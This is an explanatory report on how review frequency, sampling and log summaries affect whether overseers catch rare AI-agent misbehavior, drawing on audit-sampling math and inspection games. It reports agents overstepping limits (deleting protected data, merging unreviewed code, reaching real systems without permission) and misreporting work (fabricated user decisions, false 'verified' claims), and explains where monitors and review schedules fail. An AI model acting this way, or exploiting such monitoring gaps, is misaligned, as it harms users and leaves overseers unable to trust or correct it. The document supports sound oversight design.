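# How Review Frequency and Log Summaries Affect the Detection of Rare AI Misbehavior

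## What it means to review an AI agent's logs

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as write. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists running code, calling outside software services and messaging other agents as typical actions. Companies that run agents usually keep a record of each session, and reading those records is one of the main ways to learn that an agent deleted a customer's files or entered a system without permission. Agents produce far more records than people can read, so overseers read only some of them, read them in batches, or read shortened versions. Each of these practices changes the chance of finding a rare, serious act in time to respond.

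### What a transcript contains

A transcript, or log, is the stored record of one session. It starts with the instructions, and the rest is mostly a repeated cycle in which the model reasons, calls a tool (to run a command, open a file or fetch a web page) and receives the result. In the security tests that Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* examines, this cycle ran with no human turn in between. Some logs leave out the reasoning and include only the messages, tool calls and results.

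The evidence of a bad decision is often scattered through this record. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, split transcripts into pieces, each either a paragraph from the agent's messages or a tool call with its result, and asked monitors to find the pieces that mattered. In one example, an agent cleaning up a session deletes saved data that the user had required it to keep. The delete command looks routine to a reader who has not seen that requirement.

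A log's length is usually given in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, each worth about three-quarters of an English word. *Interlock* (2026), a paper on agents doing long tasks, reports a mean of about 84,000 tokens and 42 tool calls across 32,370 completed runs, with one run in twenty exceeding 171,000 tokens. Research agents can run longer. Of the 1,170 transcripts in *IdeaTrail* (2026), 98.5% exceeded 64,000 tokens, and the longest had almost 256,000. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), many leading models in late 2026 could take in at least about that much at once. Some runs are much longer still. One of Anthropic's test runs contained 1,881 actions, and *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) cites work on coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens, though such totals can count the same text each time the model rereads it.

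An 84,000-token transcript is roughly 63,000 words, the length of a short novel. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for prose, it takes more than four hours to read. Code and error messages take longer to read than prose.

### Who reads it, and when

The cheapest way to review logs is to apply a fixed rule, such as "flag any session that contains a public internet address". A monitor model, which is a language model with written instructions about what to look for, costs more. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a detailed rubric. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued the opposite case for every session that Opus had rated severe. A third model, Claude Fable, drafted the rubrics from short descriptions and examples. People then reviewed the rubrics, rewrote them where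 needed and spot-checked the verdicts.

Operators often use these readers in sequence. In a 2026 search of its own records, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Passing a flagged session to a more careful and more expensive reader is called escalation. *Hodoscope* (2026) points out that rules and prompted monitors both require somebody to think of the failure first. Its tool summarizes individual actions and maps them so that people can look at whatever one group of agents does unusually often.

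When a log is reviewed matters as much as who reviews it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a form of live blocking, in which a classifier stops a suspicious tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In offline monitoring, a reviewer reads the record after the action has taken place. Overseers can choose to wait, skip sessions or shorten them mainly in offline monitoring.

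### What counts as misbehavior

Misbehavior means an act that the user or operator did not authorize and would object to, including a false account of the agent's own work. A bad session is one with at least one severe instance. Transluce counts an instance as severe if it is flagrant or has serious consequences. Its severe cases include an agent that merged unreviewed code into a live product without permission. In another severe case, an agent's broken question tool returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent made up sixteen specific decisions, recorded them as the user's, and committed them to the project. A third agent listed a menu link as "verified working" on a page it could not open. This was also a false report, but a trivial one, because the user could check the link by looking.

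How common bad sessions are depends on what counts as bad and whose sessions the reviewer reads. Transluce found severe weakening of oversight in 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset and severe overstatement of success in 1.8%. The figures were 0.0% and 0.1% in its own staff's sessions.

Review is harder when misbehavior is far rarer. Consider a company whose agents complete 100,000 sessions a week, five of them bad, or 1 in 20,000. This rate is realistic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports unauthorized access to real systems in six of 141,006 runs, about 1 in 23,500, counting only the runs the search found. If the company's sessions average the same length as those in *Interlock*, its agents write 8.4 billion tokens a week. Reading all of them would take about 11,000 people working full time.

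Each of the company's five bad sessions contains a single critical act, such as publishing a malicious software package, but other harm appears only across many sessions. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to click a button on a website. The click could be a test of the page or one of thousands in a scheme to defraud advertisers. Even a perfect reader would miss the fraud if they read each session separately. The paper's method is to summarize each interaction and then summarize hundreds of those summaries together, usually for one user, so compression makes detection possible here. Such harm should be counted by account, since rates per session have little meaning.

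### The quantities involved

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of transcripts, or of actions, that gets any review | Reviewers open 5,000 of 100,000 transcripts: 5% |
| Cadence | How often reviews take place, given as the interval T between them | A review every Monday: T = 7 days |
| Review lag (L) | Time from the start of a review to a usable finding | Monday's review confirms a break-in on Wednesday: L = 2 days |
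| Intervention window (w) | Time after an act during which discovering it can still prevent or limit the harm | Customers will install a faulty update six hours after the agent uploads it: w = 6 hours |
| Compression | Replacing a transcript with a shorter record for the reader | A 400-token summary stands in for 84,000 tokens |
| Retention | Probability that the evidence of a bad act survives into the shorter record | Eight of ten summaries mention the deleted files: 80% |
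| Recall | Share of truly bad sessions that a reviewer or monitor flags | A monitor flags four of the five bad sessions: 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless sessions that a reviewer or monitor flags | A monitor flags 1,000 of 99,995 harmless sessions: 1% |
| Base rate | Share of all sessions that are truly bad | 5 in 100,000: 0.005% |

Some of these measures are easy to misread. A monitor that reads only the last 50,000 tokens of each session has full coverage by transcript, but it skips about 40% of an average transcript, so its coverage by action is poor. In the running example, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 1,000 false alarms a week, compared with at most five true ones.

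Recall can only be measured on sessions already known to be bad. Anthropic, for instance, ran part of its training monitor on a set of known reward hacks, tricks that earn a model a good score without doing the task properly, and detected about 90% of them. The monitor was unreliable on hacks in which the model did only the part of a task that would be graded, and its misses were concentrated there. Recall therefore depends on the mix of cases tested.

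### Reading later, reading fewer, reading less of each

"We review the logs weekly" can describe three different practices. In batching, reviewers let transcripts accumulate and read them together, so they may still read every session in full, but later. In sampling, they never read most sessions, however promptly they read the rest. In summarizing, they cover every session but read only a summary, which omits part of what happened.

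The difference shows up even when the amount of reading is the same. Suppose the company can read 5% of its weekly tokens, about 420 million. It could read 5,000 full transcripts picked at random, which would include one of the bad sessions about once every four weeks. Or it could read a summary of about 4,200 tokens for each of the 100,000 sessions. Reviewers would then see summaries of all five bad sessions every week, but could detect the misbehavior only if the summaries included the evidence. Batching saves on staffing without reducing the number of tokens, since one team can do the reading on Mondays and nobody has to be on call at night. The drawback is that nobody reviews an act on Tuesday until six days later.

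In practice, ways of saving review effort are combined. Anthropic says that before the summer of 2026, it generally ran automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. More frequent reviews would have reduced the delay, but transcripts outside the sample would still have gone unreviewed.

### The chance of catching a bad act in time

For a reviewer to catch a bad act in time, four things have to happen in order. The review has to select the session, the evidence has to survive any compression, the reader has to recognize it, and the finding has to arrive within the intervention window. The chance of all four is a product:

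P(caught in time) = P(selected) × P(survives, given selected) × P(recognized, given selected and surviving) × P(within the window, given all of these)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and assumes nothing about how agents or reviewers behave. Suppose the company reads summaries of a random 20% of sessions, the summaries keep the evidence of misbehavior 80% of the time, readers recognize that evidence 90% of the time, and half of the findings come soon enough. The company then catches 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 7.2%, of bad sessions in time. With five bad sessions a week, that is about one every three weeks.

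Perfect readers would raise the 7.2% only to 8%, while summarizing every session, with the other factors unchanged, would raise it to 36%. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so improving a stage that already works well adds little.

Some factors equal one under particular arrangements. The survival factor is one when reviewers read full transcripts, because nothing is lost to compression, and the timeliness factor is one when a live check stops the action. Leaving out timeliness, the last factor, gives the chance of finding the act at all, which is 14.4% in the example. Even a late discovery is useful because the company can then warn victims and repair the fault.

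Recognition often requires both a monitor to flag a session and a person to uphold the flag. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct flags on faulty training environments as false alarms. If a monitor flags 90% of bad sessions and people uphold 80% of those flags, recognition is 72%. If a monitor's recall was measured on summaries, the figure already reflects the evidence they lost, so multiplying it by retention counts that loss twice and understates detection.

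### Why the factors move together

The word "given" in the formula matters because teams tend to measure each stage separately, on whatever cases they have, and then multiply the averages. Multiplying the averages works only if the stages succeed and fail independently, which there are good reasons to doubt.

Long sessions are harder to review. A summary of fixed size has to leave out more of a long session than of a short one, and some monitors also perform poorly on long sessions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two were almost perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop.

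Suppose half of the bad sessions are short and half are long, and that retention and recognition are each 95% for the short ones and 40% for the long ones. Both average 67.5%, and multiplying those averages gives a detection rate of 46%. The true rate is 53%, the average of 90% for short sessions and 16% for long ones. Multiplying the averages underestimates overall detection in this example and hides the low detection rate for long sessions.

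The error can also make detection look better than it is. Suppose reviewers read full transcripts and open every long session, because those look riskier, but only one short session in five. Selection then averages 60% and recognition 67.5%, and multiplying them gives an estimated detection rate of about 40%. The reviewers actually catch under 30%, because they spend most of their reading on long sessions, where they are worst at recognizing misbehavior.

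An agent's own reasoning can also make the stages fail together. In one of the 2026 incidents, the agent kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic later ran new offline monitors on the transcript, the monitors missed the case because this reasoning led them to judge that no real harm was occurring. A summarizer reading the same transcript could plausibly make the same mistake, in which case retention and recognition would both fail on that session.

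A single setting can disable both a live filter and the later review meant to catch what the filter misses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a flag meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous requests on the platforms where contractors rated Anthropic's models. As a result, no flagged exchanges from that traffic reached a reviewer.

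## How many logs must be read to find a rare event

Reviewers can recognize a bad session only if they select it for review. If they select sessions at random, the chance of picking it is easy to calculate.

Suppose a share p of all sessions is bad and reviewers open m sessions at random. Each reading turns up a harmless session with probability 1 − p. If the readings are independent, all m of them turn up harmless sessions with probability (1 − p)^m, so

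P(at least one find) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

Solving for m gives the number of readings needed for a chosen chance P of success: m = log(1 − P) / log(1 − p). Food inspectors use the same formula. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a planning table from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), gives 300 samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation when the true rate is 1%, and 2,995 when it is 0.1%. An event ten times rarer therefore requires about ten times as many samples. At the running example's rate of 1 in 20,000, the company would need about 60,000 readings for the same 95% chance.

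That figure assumes a reader who recognizes every bad session. If recall is s, a random reading produces a find only when the session is bad and the reader notices, which has probability sp. The formula becomes

P(at least one find) = 1 − (1 − sp)^m

The company needs about 75,000 readings if recall is 80%, and about 120,000 if recall is 50%, which is more than the number of logs its agents produce in a week.

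### One week's logs

The 60,000 figure is based on independent draws from an endless supply of sessions. A week's logs are finite, and if exactly five of the 100,000 sessions are bad, reading about 45,000 of them gives the same 95% chance. The difference comes from repeats. If someone drew 60,000 times from the week's pile, putting each transcript back, they would see only about 45,000 different sessions, and the other 15,000 draws would be repeats. Reviewers can avoid this by setting each transcript aside after reading it, which statisticians call sampling without replacement.

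If reviewers read m of N sessions, each bad session has a 1 − m/N chance of going unread. With K bad sessions, the chance that all of them go unread is very nearly (1 − m/N)^K. For K = 5, this chance falls to 5% once reviewers have read 45% of the sessions.

| Bad sessions among 100,000 | Chance of at least one find with 5,000 readings | Readings for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95,000 |
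| 5 | 23% | 45,000 |
| 20 | 64% | 14,000 |
| 50 | 92% | 5,800 |

If only one session is bad, the chance of selecting it equals the coverage. Imperfect recall raises all these requirements. With five bad sessions and recall below about 45%, even reading every log gives less than a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The right figure is 45,000 if the company wants to know about last week's logs, and 60,000 if it wants to know about the agents' underlying tendency to misbehave, which also affects next week's logs. If that tendency produces an average of five bad sessions a week, the actual number will vary, and about one week in 150 will have none.

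Either figure is far more than people can read. At the reading speed estimated earlier, 45,000 transcripts a week would require about 5,000 full-time readers. A smaller sample can still reveal a recurring problem, but it can miss nearly every instance. A company that reads 5,000 transcripts a week will have read 60,000 after twelve weeks, which gives it a 95% chance of having found at least one bad session. By then, about 60 bad sessions will have taken place, and reviewers will have opened about three of them.

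### What a clean sample shows

If five of the week's sessions are bad, a reviewer who reads 5,000 randomly chosen logs will miss all five 77% of the time.

Suppose reviewers read n sessions and find no misbehavior. The upper limit on the misbehavior rate is usually taken to be the highest rate p at which n sessions would still contain no misbehavior at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This upper 95% confidence limit is called the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975.

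If the company reads 5,000 of a week's 100,000 logs and finds nothing, it can conclude that there were probably no more than about 60 bad sessions (3 in 5,000), which is twelve times the true number. With recall of 80%, the limit rises to 75, because the rule becomes 3/(sn), where s is recall and n is the number of logs read. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly it looked for harm, how many patients it followed, and for how long. If nobody has measured the reviewers' recall, the number of logs read is not enough to set a limit.

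The rule also works for subgroups. If only 100 of the 5,000 readings involved agents that can publish software, the limit for those agents is 3%. A clean result is much stronger when reviewers read nearly all the logs. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of residents, rather than 10%, report no burglaries. If the company's reviewers read 99,000 of its 100,000 logs and recognized every bad session they read, a single bad session would have only a 1% chance of being missed.

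How much a clean sample should change a risk estimate depends on what was known beforehand. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a new contrast agent for medical scans that 167 patients received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, although the old agent's risk was 0.15%. Suppose doctors had initially expected the two agents to be about equally risky, and had been 95% sure that the new one was less than five times as risky as the old one. Updating that belief with the 167 clean cases gives an estimated risk of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%.

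The company can do the same if it assumes that its agents resemble those in Anthropic's security tests, where the known rate was 6 in 141,006. Adding a week's 5,000 clean readings makes the rate 6 in 146,006, which only moves the estimate from 1 in 23,500 to 1 in 24,300. The weak point is the starting assumption. In the contrast-agent example, Winkler and colleagues found that priors meant to be neutral gave upper limits anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%.

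They also warn against using the cautious upper limit in further calculations. One author's daughter was the first newborn to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gave 5.3%. An overseer who applied the rule of three to a monitor with no recorded false alarms would likewise underestimate the chance that its first alarm was real.

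### Bad sessions that share a cause

One faulty setup can produce many bad sessions. For example, if engineers mistakenly connect a test environment to the internet, every agent that runs in it could reach real systems.

Suppose the company's 100,000 sessions come from 2,000 set-ups with 50 sessions each, and all 50 sessions from one set-up go wrong. A random sample of 5,000 sessions has a 92% chance of including at least one of these 50. Reviewers who read one session from every set-up would be certain to read a faulty session, and would read only 2,000 sessions in total. Reviewers who picked 100 set-ups at random and read every session in them would also read 5,000 sessions, but would have only a 5% chance of finding the fault.

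Spreading the readings across set-ups helps much less when the fault occurs only occasionally. If it affects five of the set-up's 50 sessions, reading two or three logs per set-up finds it about 23% of the time, which is no real improvement over a simple random sample.

Clustering also makes a clean result weaker evidence that misbehavior is rare. The reviewers who read all 50 sessions from each of 100 set-ups found nothing, but if a faulty set-up spoils all its sessions, their 5,000 readings amount to only 100 independent checks. By the rule of three, up to 3% of set-ups could still be faulty, which is 60 set-ups and 3,000 bad sessions a week.

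However, finding one bad session can lead a reviewer to the rest. Under FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British edition of the international standard on audit sampling, an auditor who finds errors with a common feature, such as a location or a period of time, may identify every item with that feature and extend the checks to all of them. A log reviewer who did this after finding one bad session would read the other 49 from the same set-up.

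### Reading the riskier sessions first

Reviewers usually have some idea where trouble is likely. Suppose the agent can change live systems in 10,000 of the week's sessions, and four of the five bad sessions are among these. Choosing all 5,000 sessions to read from this group raises the chance of finding at least one bad session from 23% to 94%, and the average number found from one every four weeks to two a week. The reviewers' guess does not have to be very good, because the chance would still be 50% if the group contained only one of the five bad sessions.

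Reading only high-risk sessions fails if all five bad sessions are among the 90,000 ranked as safe. Reserving 1,000 readings for those 90,000 sessions would give reviewers a 5% chance of finding a bad one each week, or about 95% over a year. If all five are instead in the high-risk group, the reserve lowers the weekly chance of finding one from 94% to 87%. The reserve can therefore show over time that the risk ranking is wrong, but it is unlikely to catch any particular act.

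A company that reports how common misbehavior is needs to select logs at random rather than target suspicious ones. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates audits of US public companies. Its standard *AS 1105* lets auditors select items because they look suspicious or risky, but they cannot project the results to the whole population. The FRC lets auditors divide a population into groups and sample each one, but each group's results apply only to that group. A company that wants an overall rate therefore needs to read random logs from every group and weight the results by group size.

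### How financial auditors sample

As American companies grew in the early twentieth century, auditors stopped checking every transaction and began testing a sample. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, defines sampling risk as the possibility that a sample leads to a different conclusion than a check of everything would. Nonsampling risk covers all other causes of a wrong conclusion, such as an auditor missing a misstatement in a document they examined. For logs, coverage governs sampling risk, and recall is part of nonsampling risk.

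When auditors test an internal control, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment, they first set a tolerable rate of deviation, which is the highest rate of rule-breaking they would accept without changing how much they plan to rely on the control. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable when the auditor wants high assurance from the sample, and 10% or more when other tests support it. In its example, an auditor with a tolerable rate of 5% finds no deviations in 60 items and may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. This agrees with the rule of three, which gives 3/60, or 5%. Finding two or more deviations could justify concluding that the risk is too high.

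Discovery sampling is the variant for errors that ought to be very rare. AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* describes how the auditor chooses a confidence level and a minimum unacceptable error rate, then takes a sample with no errors as evidence that the true rate is lower. At 95% confidence, this takes 59 items for a rate of 5% and 149 for 2%. Auditors can usually ignore the size of the population because they examine only a small part of it, but a company that has to read nearly half its logs needs to account for the total. In the running example, the finite-population correction reduces the number of logs the company has to read by 15,000.

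The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they judge sampling risk to be unjustified, rather than sample those items. One example is an item whose potential misstatement could by itself reach the tolerable amount. If the costs and consequences do not justify accepting any uncertainty, auditors have to examine all the data.

FRC requires a sample large enough to reduce sampling risk to an acceptably low level, and every item must have a chance of selection. Two of its other requirements would be strict by the standards of log review:

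- If auditors cannot check a selected item or find a suitable alternative, for example because the paperwork is lost, they must count it as an error. A missing or truncated transcript would then count as a bad session.
- Auditors may treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has given them a high degree of certainty that it does not represent the rest. Reviewers could not dismiss a bad session as a one-off just because it looked odd.

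Sampling also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. The PCAOB notes that an auditor looking for unrecorded sales has to start from a source such as shipping documents, because a sample of recorded sales cannot include the missing ones. Log reviewers have the same problem when a setting turns logging off, as happened with Anthropic's contractor traffic. They would need an outside record to compare with the logs, such as bills for computing time.

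### Where the comparison with auditing breaks down

Auditors mostly want to estimate a rate or a total, and can tolerate some error in the estimate. In one of PCAOB's examples, an auditor finds $3,000 of overstatements in a sample of 50 of an account's 1,000 items, projects this to $60,000 for the whole account, and compares the result with the tolerable misstatement. Missing one small error changes the total only slightly. But 99,999 harmless sessions do not offset the harm from one malicious software package, and a tolerable rate of 5% would mean accepting 5,000 bad sessions a week.

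Auditors can tolerate a deviation rate of a few percent partly because a deviation from a control is often harmless. For example, a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper. By contrast, a bad session, as defined here, already contains a severe act.

Auditors rarely depend on one sample, either. The PCAOB describes a planning model that multiplies the chances that successive safeguards fail. Suppose an auditor accepts a 5% risk of overlooking a large misstatement and does not assume that one is unlikely. If the company's controls would miss it half the time and the auditor's other tests would miss it 30% of the time, the sample can be allowed to miss it 33% of the time, because 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33 is about 5%. An AI company could likewise accept a weaker sample if live blocking and automated monitors came first. But the model treats the risks as independent, and one cause can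 defeat several checks, as happened with the agent that kept asserting its surroundings were simulated.

The rule about individually important items carries over to logs much better. A session in which an agent publishes software or deletes customer data resembles an account entry large enough to make the whole statement wrong, so there is a good case for examining every such session and sampling only the rest. The situations that the PCAOB lists as suited to a complete check include a small number of large items and a procedure that auditors can automate and apply to everything. For logs, that procedure would be screening by monitors. Finding fraud, unlike finding an error, also ordinarily requires auditors to look more broadly for what else may be wrong, however little the fraud changes the estimated rate.

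### Comprehension audits of automated AI research

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to people. AI now writes most of the new code at leading AI companies, and the paper proposes testing whether the humans responsible still understand it. An independent auditor would pick a contribution, such as a change to a training method, and question the team about it in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. Team members could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution until the team understood it.

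The proposal includes a table of how many random audits are needed for a given chance of finding at least one failure. The last row below is an addition that applies the same formula to the rate in the running example.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
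| 1 in 20,000 | 13,900 | 46,100 | 92,100 |

Seventeen audits a quarter is a small number, but it is enough because the target is a widespread loss of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues say that early detection at lower failure rates depends on risk cues, such as rising output with less human review. They would still choose some audits at random, or by stratified sampling across teams, to track trends. They assume in their table that failures are independent. If one team's habits cause most of the failures, seventeen audits of another team will find very few of them.

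The scheme is still a proposal. The suggested pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. It would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if the true failure rate were 10%. If all 22 teams passed, the true rate could still be as high as about 13%. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a clean pilot could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audits miss gaps. They would therefore have auditors also record minor gaps, which should be common enough to count. Log reviewers could track lesser violations too, but they would first have to show that these rise and fall with the severe ones.

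## How the time between reviews affects what can be prevented

A company that reads all its logs once a month will find the same bad sessions as one that reads them every day, if its reviewers are equally good. How much harm the delay allows depends on what happens between the misbehavior and the review.

### The case for reading later

Late review is as good as early review if the company keeps every log, its reviewers eventually read all of them, the company can undo any harm they find, and no misbehavior repeats in the meantime.

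Logs do not always last until the review. If a company deletes logs after 30 days and reviews them every 90, two-thirds of them will be gone before anyone reads them. People who misbehave also have reasons to remove evidence. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 investigated cases of people defrauding their employers and reports that the perpetrator deleted or withheld electronic files in 17% of them. Companies can reduce this risk by storing logs where neither the agents nor their users can alter them.

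If every transcript must eventually be read, the company can't rely on sampling, and its monitors need enough capacity to keep up. Suppose its agents complete 100,000 sessions a week and the monitors can process only 90,000. The backlog grows by 10,000 transcripts a week and reaches 520,000 after a year. That is almost six weeks of work, so each new transcript will wait that long if the monitors take the oldest first.

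A company can withdraw a malicious software package, but this does not remove it from the computers of customers who have already installed it. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, stopping the source of a harm may not undo its earlier effects once they have spread to other systems. *StepSafe* (2026), a paper on monitors that judge an agent's actions before they run, accounts for this in its scoring. A monitor that intervenes after the last preventable action gets no credit for prevention, although a late flag can still help with diagnosis.

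The last condition, that nothing bad repeats, does not hold when the cause persists. A faulty setup that spoils 50 sessions a week will have spoiled 200 by the end of a four-week review cycle. If reviewers had found the fault on the first day, engineers could have prevented most of those sessions from being spoiled.

Delay matters least when a review is meant to measure how often agents misbehave. One monthly review gives as accurate an estimate of last month's rate as daily reviews of the same logs. The rest of this section covers reviews meant to lead to action.

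### From delay to prevention

Suppose reviews take place every T days, and each one covers everything recorded since the last. If a bad act happens at a random moment, it is equally likely to fall at any point between two reviews. The wait for the next review is therefore between 0 and T, and T/2 on average. Reviewers then need a further time L, the review lag, to reach a usable finding:

Mean delay = T/2 + L

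To prevent the harm, the finding has to arrive within the intervention window w, so the wait can be at most w − L. Since the wait is equally likely to take any value from 0 to T,

P(within the window) = (w − L)/T, limited to between 0 and 1

The table applies both formulas to an act with a window of two days and a review lag of one day.

| Time between reviews | Mean delay | Chance of discovery in time |
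|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5 days | 100% |
| 2 days | 2 days | 50% |
| 7 days | 4.5 days | 14% |
| 30 days | 16 days | 3% |

The mean delay can be misleading on its own. With a review every two days, the mean delay equals the window for prevention, but half of the findings come too late.

This probability is the last factor in the product that gives the overall chance of catching a bad act in time. In the earlier example, it was one half, so the overall chance was 7.2%. With the window and lag used here, weekly reviews would lower the overall chance to 2.1%, and daily reviews would raise it to 14.4%.

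If the lag is longer than the window, reviewing more often does not help. For example, if customers install a faulty update six hours after an agent uploads it, and reviewers need two days to confirm a problem, no review schedule can prevent the installation. With a lag of 30 minutes, which is OpenAI's target for reviews, reviewers could catch every such upload in time by starting a review at least every five and a half hours. Even that schedule could be too slow for some acts, since a package that an agent published in one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents was online for only about an hour.

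More frequent reviews therefore help only with some acts. With weekly reviews and a one-day lag, reviewers always respond too late when the window is shorter than one day and always in time when it is longer than eight days. Suppose half of the company's bad acts have a window of six hours, and the other half have a window of 30 days because backups last that long. Switching from weekly to daily reviews would not prevent anything more. The switch helps only with acts whose windows are between one and eight days, so a company should estimate its windows before paying for more frequent reviews.

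Long sessions add another delay if reviewers receive a transcript only when the session ends. In a three-day session, reviewers can't see an act from the first day until at least two days later. Sending them unfinished transcripts avoids this delay.

The share of sessions that reviewers read can affect detection time more than how often they review. Suppose a persistent fault causes five bad sessions a week and reviewers read a random 5% of all sessions. On average, it takes 28 days for a bad session to enter the sample. Weekly reviews with a one-day lag add another 4.5 days, bringing the total to 32.5. Switching to daily reviews at the same sampling rate would reduce the total only to 29.5 days, while doubling the sample to 10% and keeping weekly reviews would reduce it to 18.5.

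### Fixed and random timing

If everyone knows that reviews take place on Monday mornings, they can predict that an act on Monday afternoon will go unreviewed for almost a week. Random timing removes this predictable gap, but usually makes the average wait for a review longer.

The simplest random schedule gives every hour the same small chance of a review, regardless of when the last one was. If the mean gap between reviews is T, the mean wait from any moment is also T, so the mean delay is T + L, compared with T/2 + L for equally spaced reviews. The mean wait is twice as long because the gaps vary in length and a random moment is more likely to fall in a long one. For a given number of reviews, equal spacing gives the shortest average wait.

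If reviews happen at random times, the chance of discovering an act within the window is 1 − e^(−(w − L)/T), where w is the length of the window, L is the lag, and T is the average time between reviews. When the act happens at a random moment, this chance is always lower than it would be with fixed reviews. With a two-day window and a one-day lag, daily reviews on a fixed schedule catch 100% of acts in time, but random reviews that average one a day catch only 63%.

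A compromise is to hold exactly one review each week, at a secret random time. The next table compares the three schedules for a company that averages one review a week. The worst moment is the one that someone who knows the rules but not the secret times would choose.

| Schedule | Mean wait from a random moment | Mean wait from the worst moment | Chance of a review within a day, random moment | Chance of a review within a day, worst moment |
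|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every Monday at 9:00 | 3.5 days | 7 days | 14% | 0% |
| Once a week, at a secret random time | 4.1 days | 4.4 days | 14% | 14% |
| Same chance every hour | 7 days | 7 days | 13% | 13% |

The secret weekly review time performs only slightly worse on average and nearly eliminates the weak spot. But anyone who learns that this week's review is over also knows there won't be another until next week. If a review has the same chance of happening every hour, knowing about past reviews doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

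The best schedule depends on why agents misbehave. The timing of an accident, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, doesn't depend on the review schedule, so fixed reviews are better. Predictability matters more when a person is using the agents for fraud and can time it to avoid reviews.

Mathematicians have studied such choices as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a version in which the inspector has fewer inspections than periods and the other party can count the inspections. If the inspector can commit to a suitable random strategy, the other party obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A company with a fixed monthly budget of reviews could lose this deterrent after using the last one. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* looks for random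 inspection times that minimize the worst-case expected loss, where the loss grows with the time until detection. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time within which the inspector must find a violation, much like the intervention window.

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, find that the best timing of inspections depends on what the inspector wants. In their model, a regulator inspects a firm whose quality changes over time and depends partly on effort that the regulator cannot see. If the regulator mainly wants information, inspections should come at fixed intervals, because one that comes soon after the last reveals little. If the regulator mainly wants to encourage effort, inspections should be random and equally likely at every moment. If the dates were predictable, the firm could make an effort just before each inspection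 and relax afterward, which Varas and colleagues call "window dressing". When both aims matter, the regulator leaves each firm alone for a set period after an inspection, then inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times.

The case for random timing is weaker for log reviews than for on-site inspections. A restaurant that knows when a hygiene inspector is coming can clean its kitchen the day before, so the inspector doesn't see its usual condition. A log records the other days too, so good behavior just before a review does not hide earlier misbehavior. Someone who knows the schedule can still use it to finish the harm before the next review, but the evidence remains if the logs are intact.

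### The cheapest interval

Frequent reviews cost more and infrequent ones let harm continue for longer, so for some kinds of harm there is a cheapest interval between the two. Suppose each review has a fixed cost c, harmful events begin at a rate of r per day, and each causes harm worth h per day until reviewers find it. Reviews every T days cost c/T per day. Each event lasts T/2 + L days on average, so the expected harm is rh(T/2 + L) per day. The total is

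Cost per day = c/T + rhT/2 + rhL

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives −c/T² + rh/2 = 0, and therefore

T* = √(2c/(rh))

If a review costs $500, events occur at a rate of 0.02 a day (one every 50 days), and each event does $5,000 of harm a day, the best interval between reviews is √10, or about 3.2 days. The total cost is then $316 a day, half for reviews and half for harm, excluding the lag term, which is the same on any schedule. The total would be $550 a day with daily reviews and $421 a day with weekly ones.

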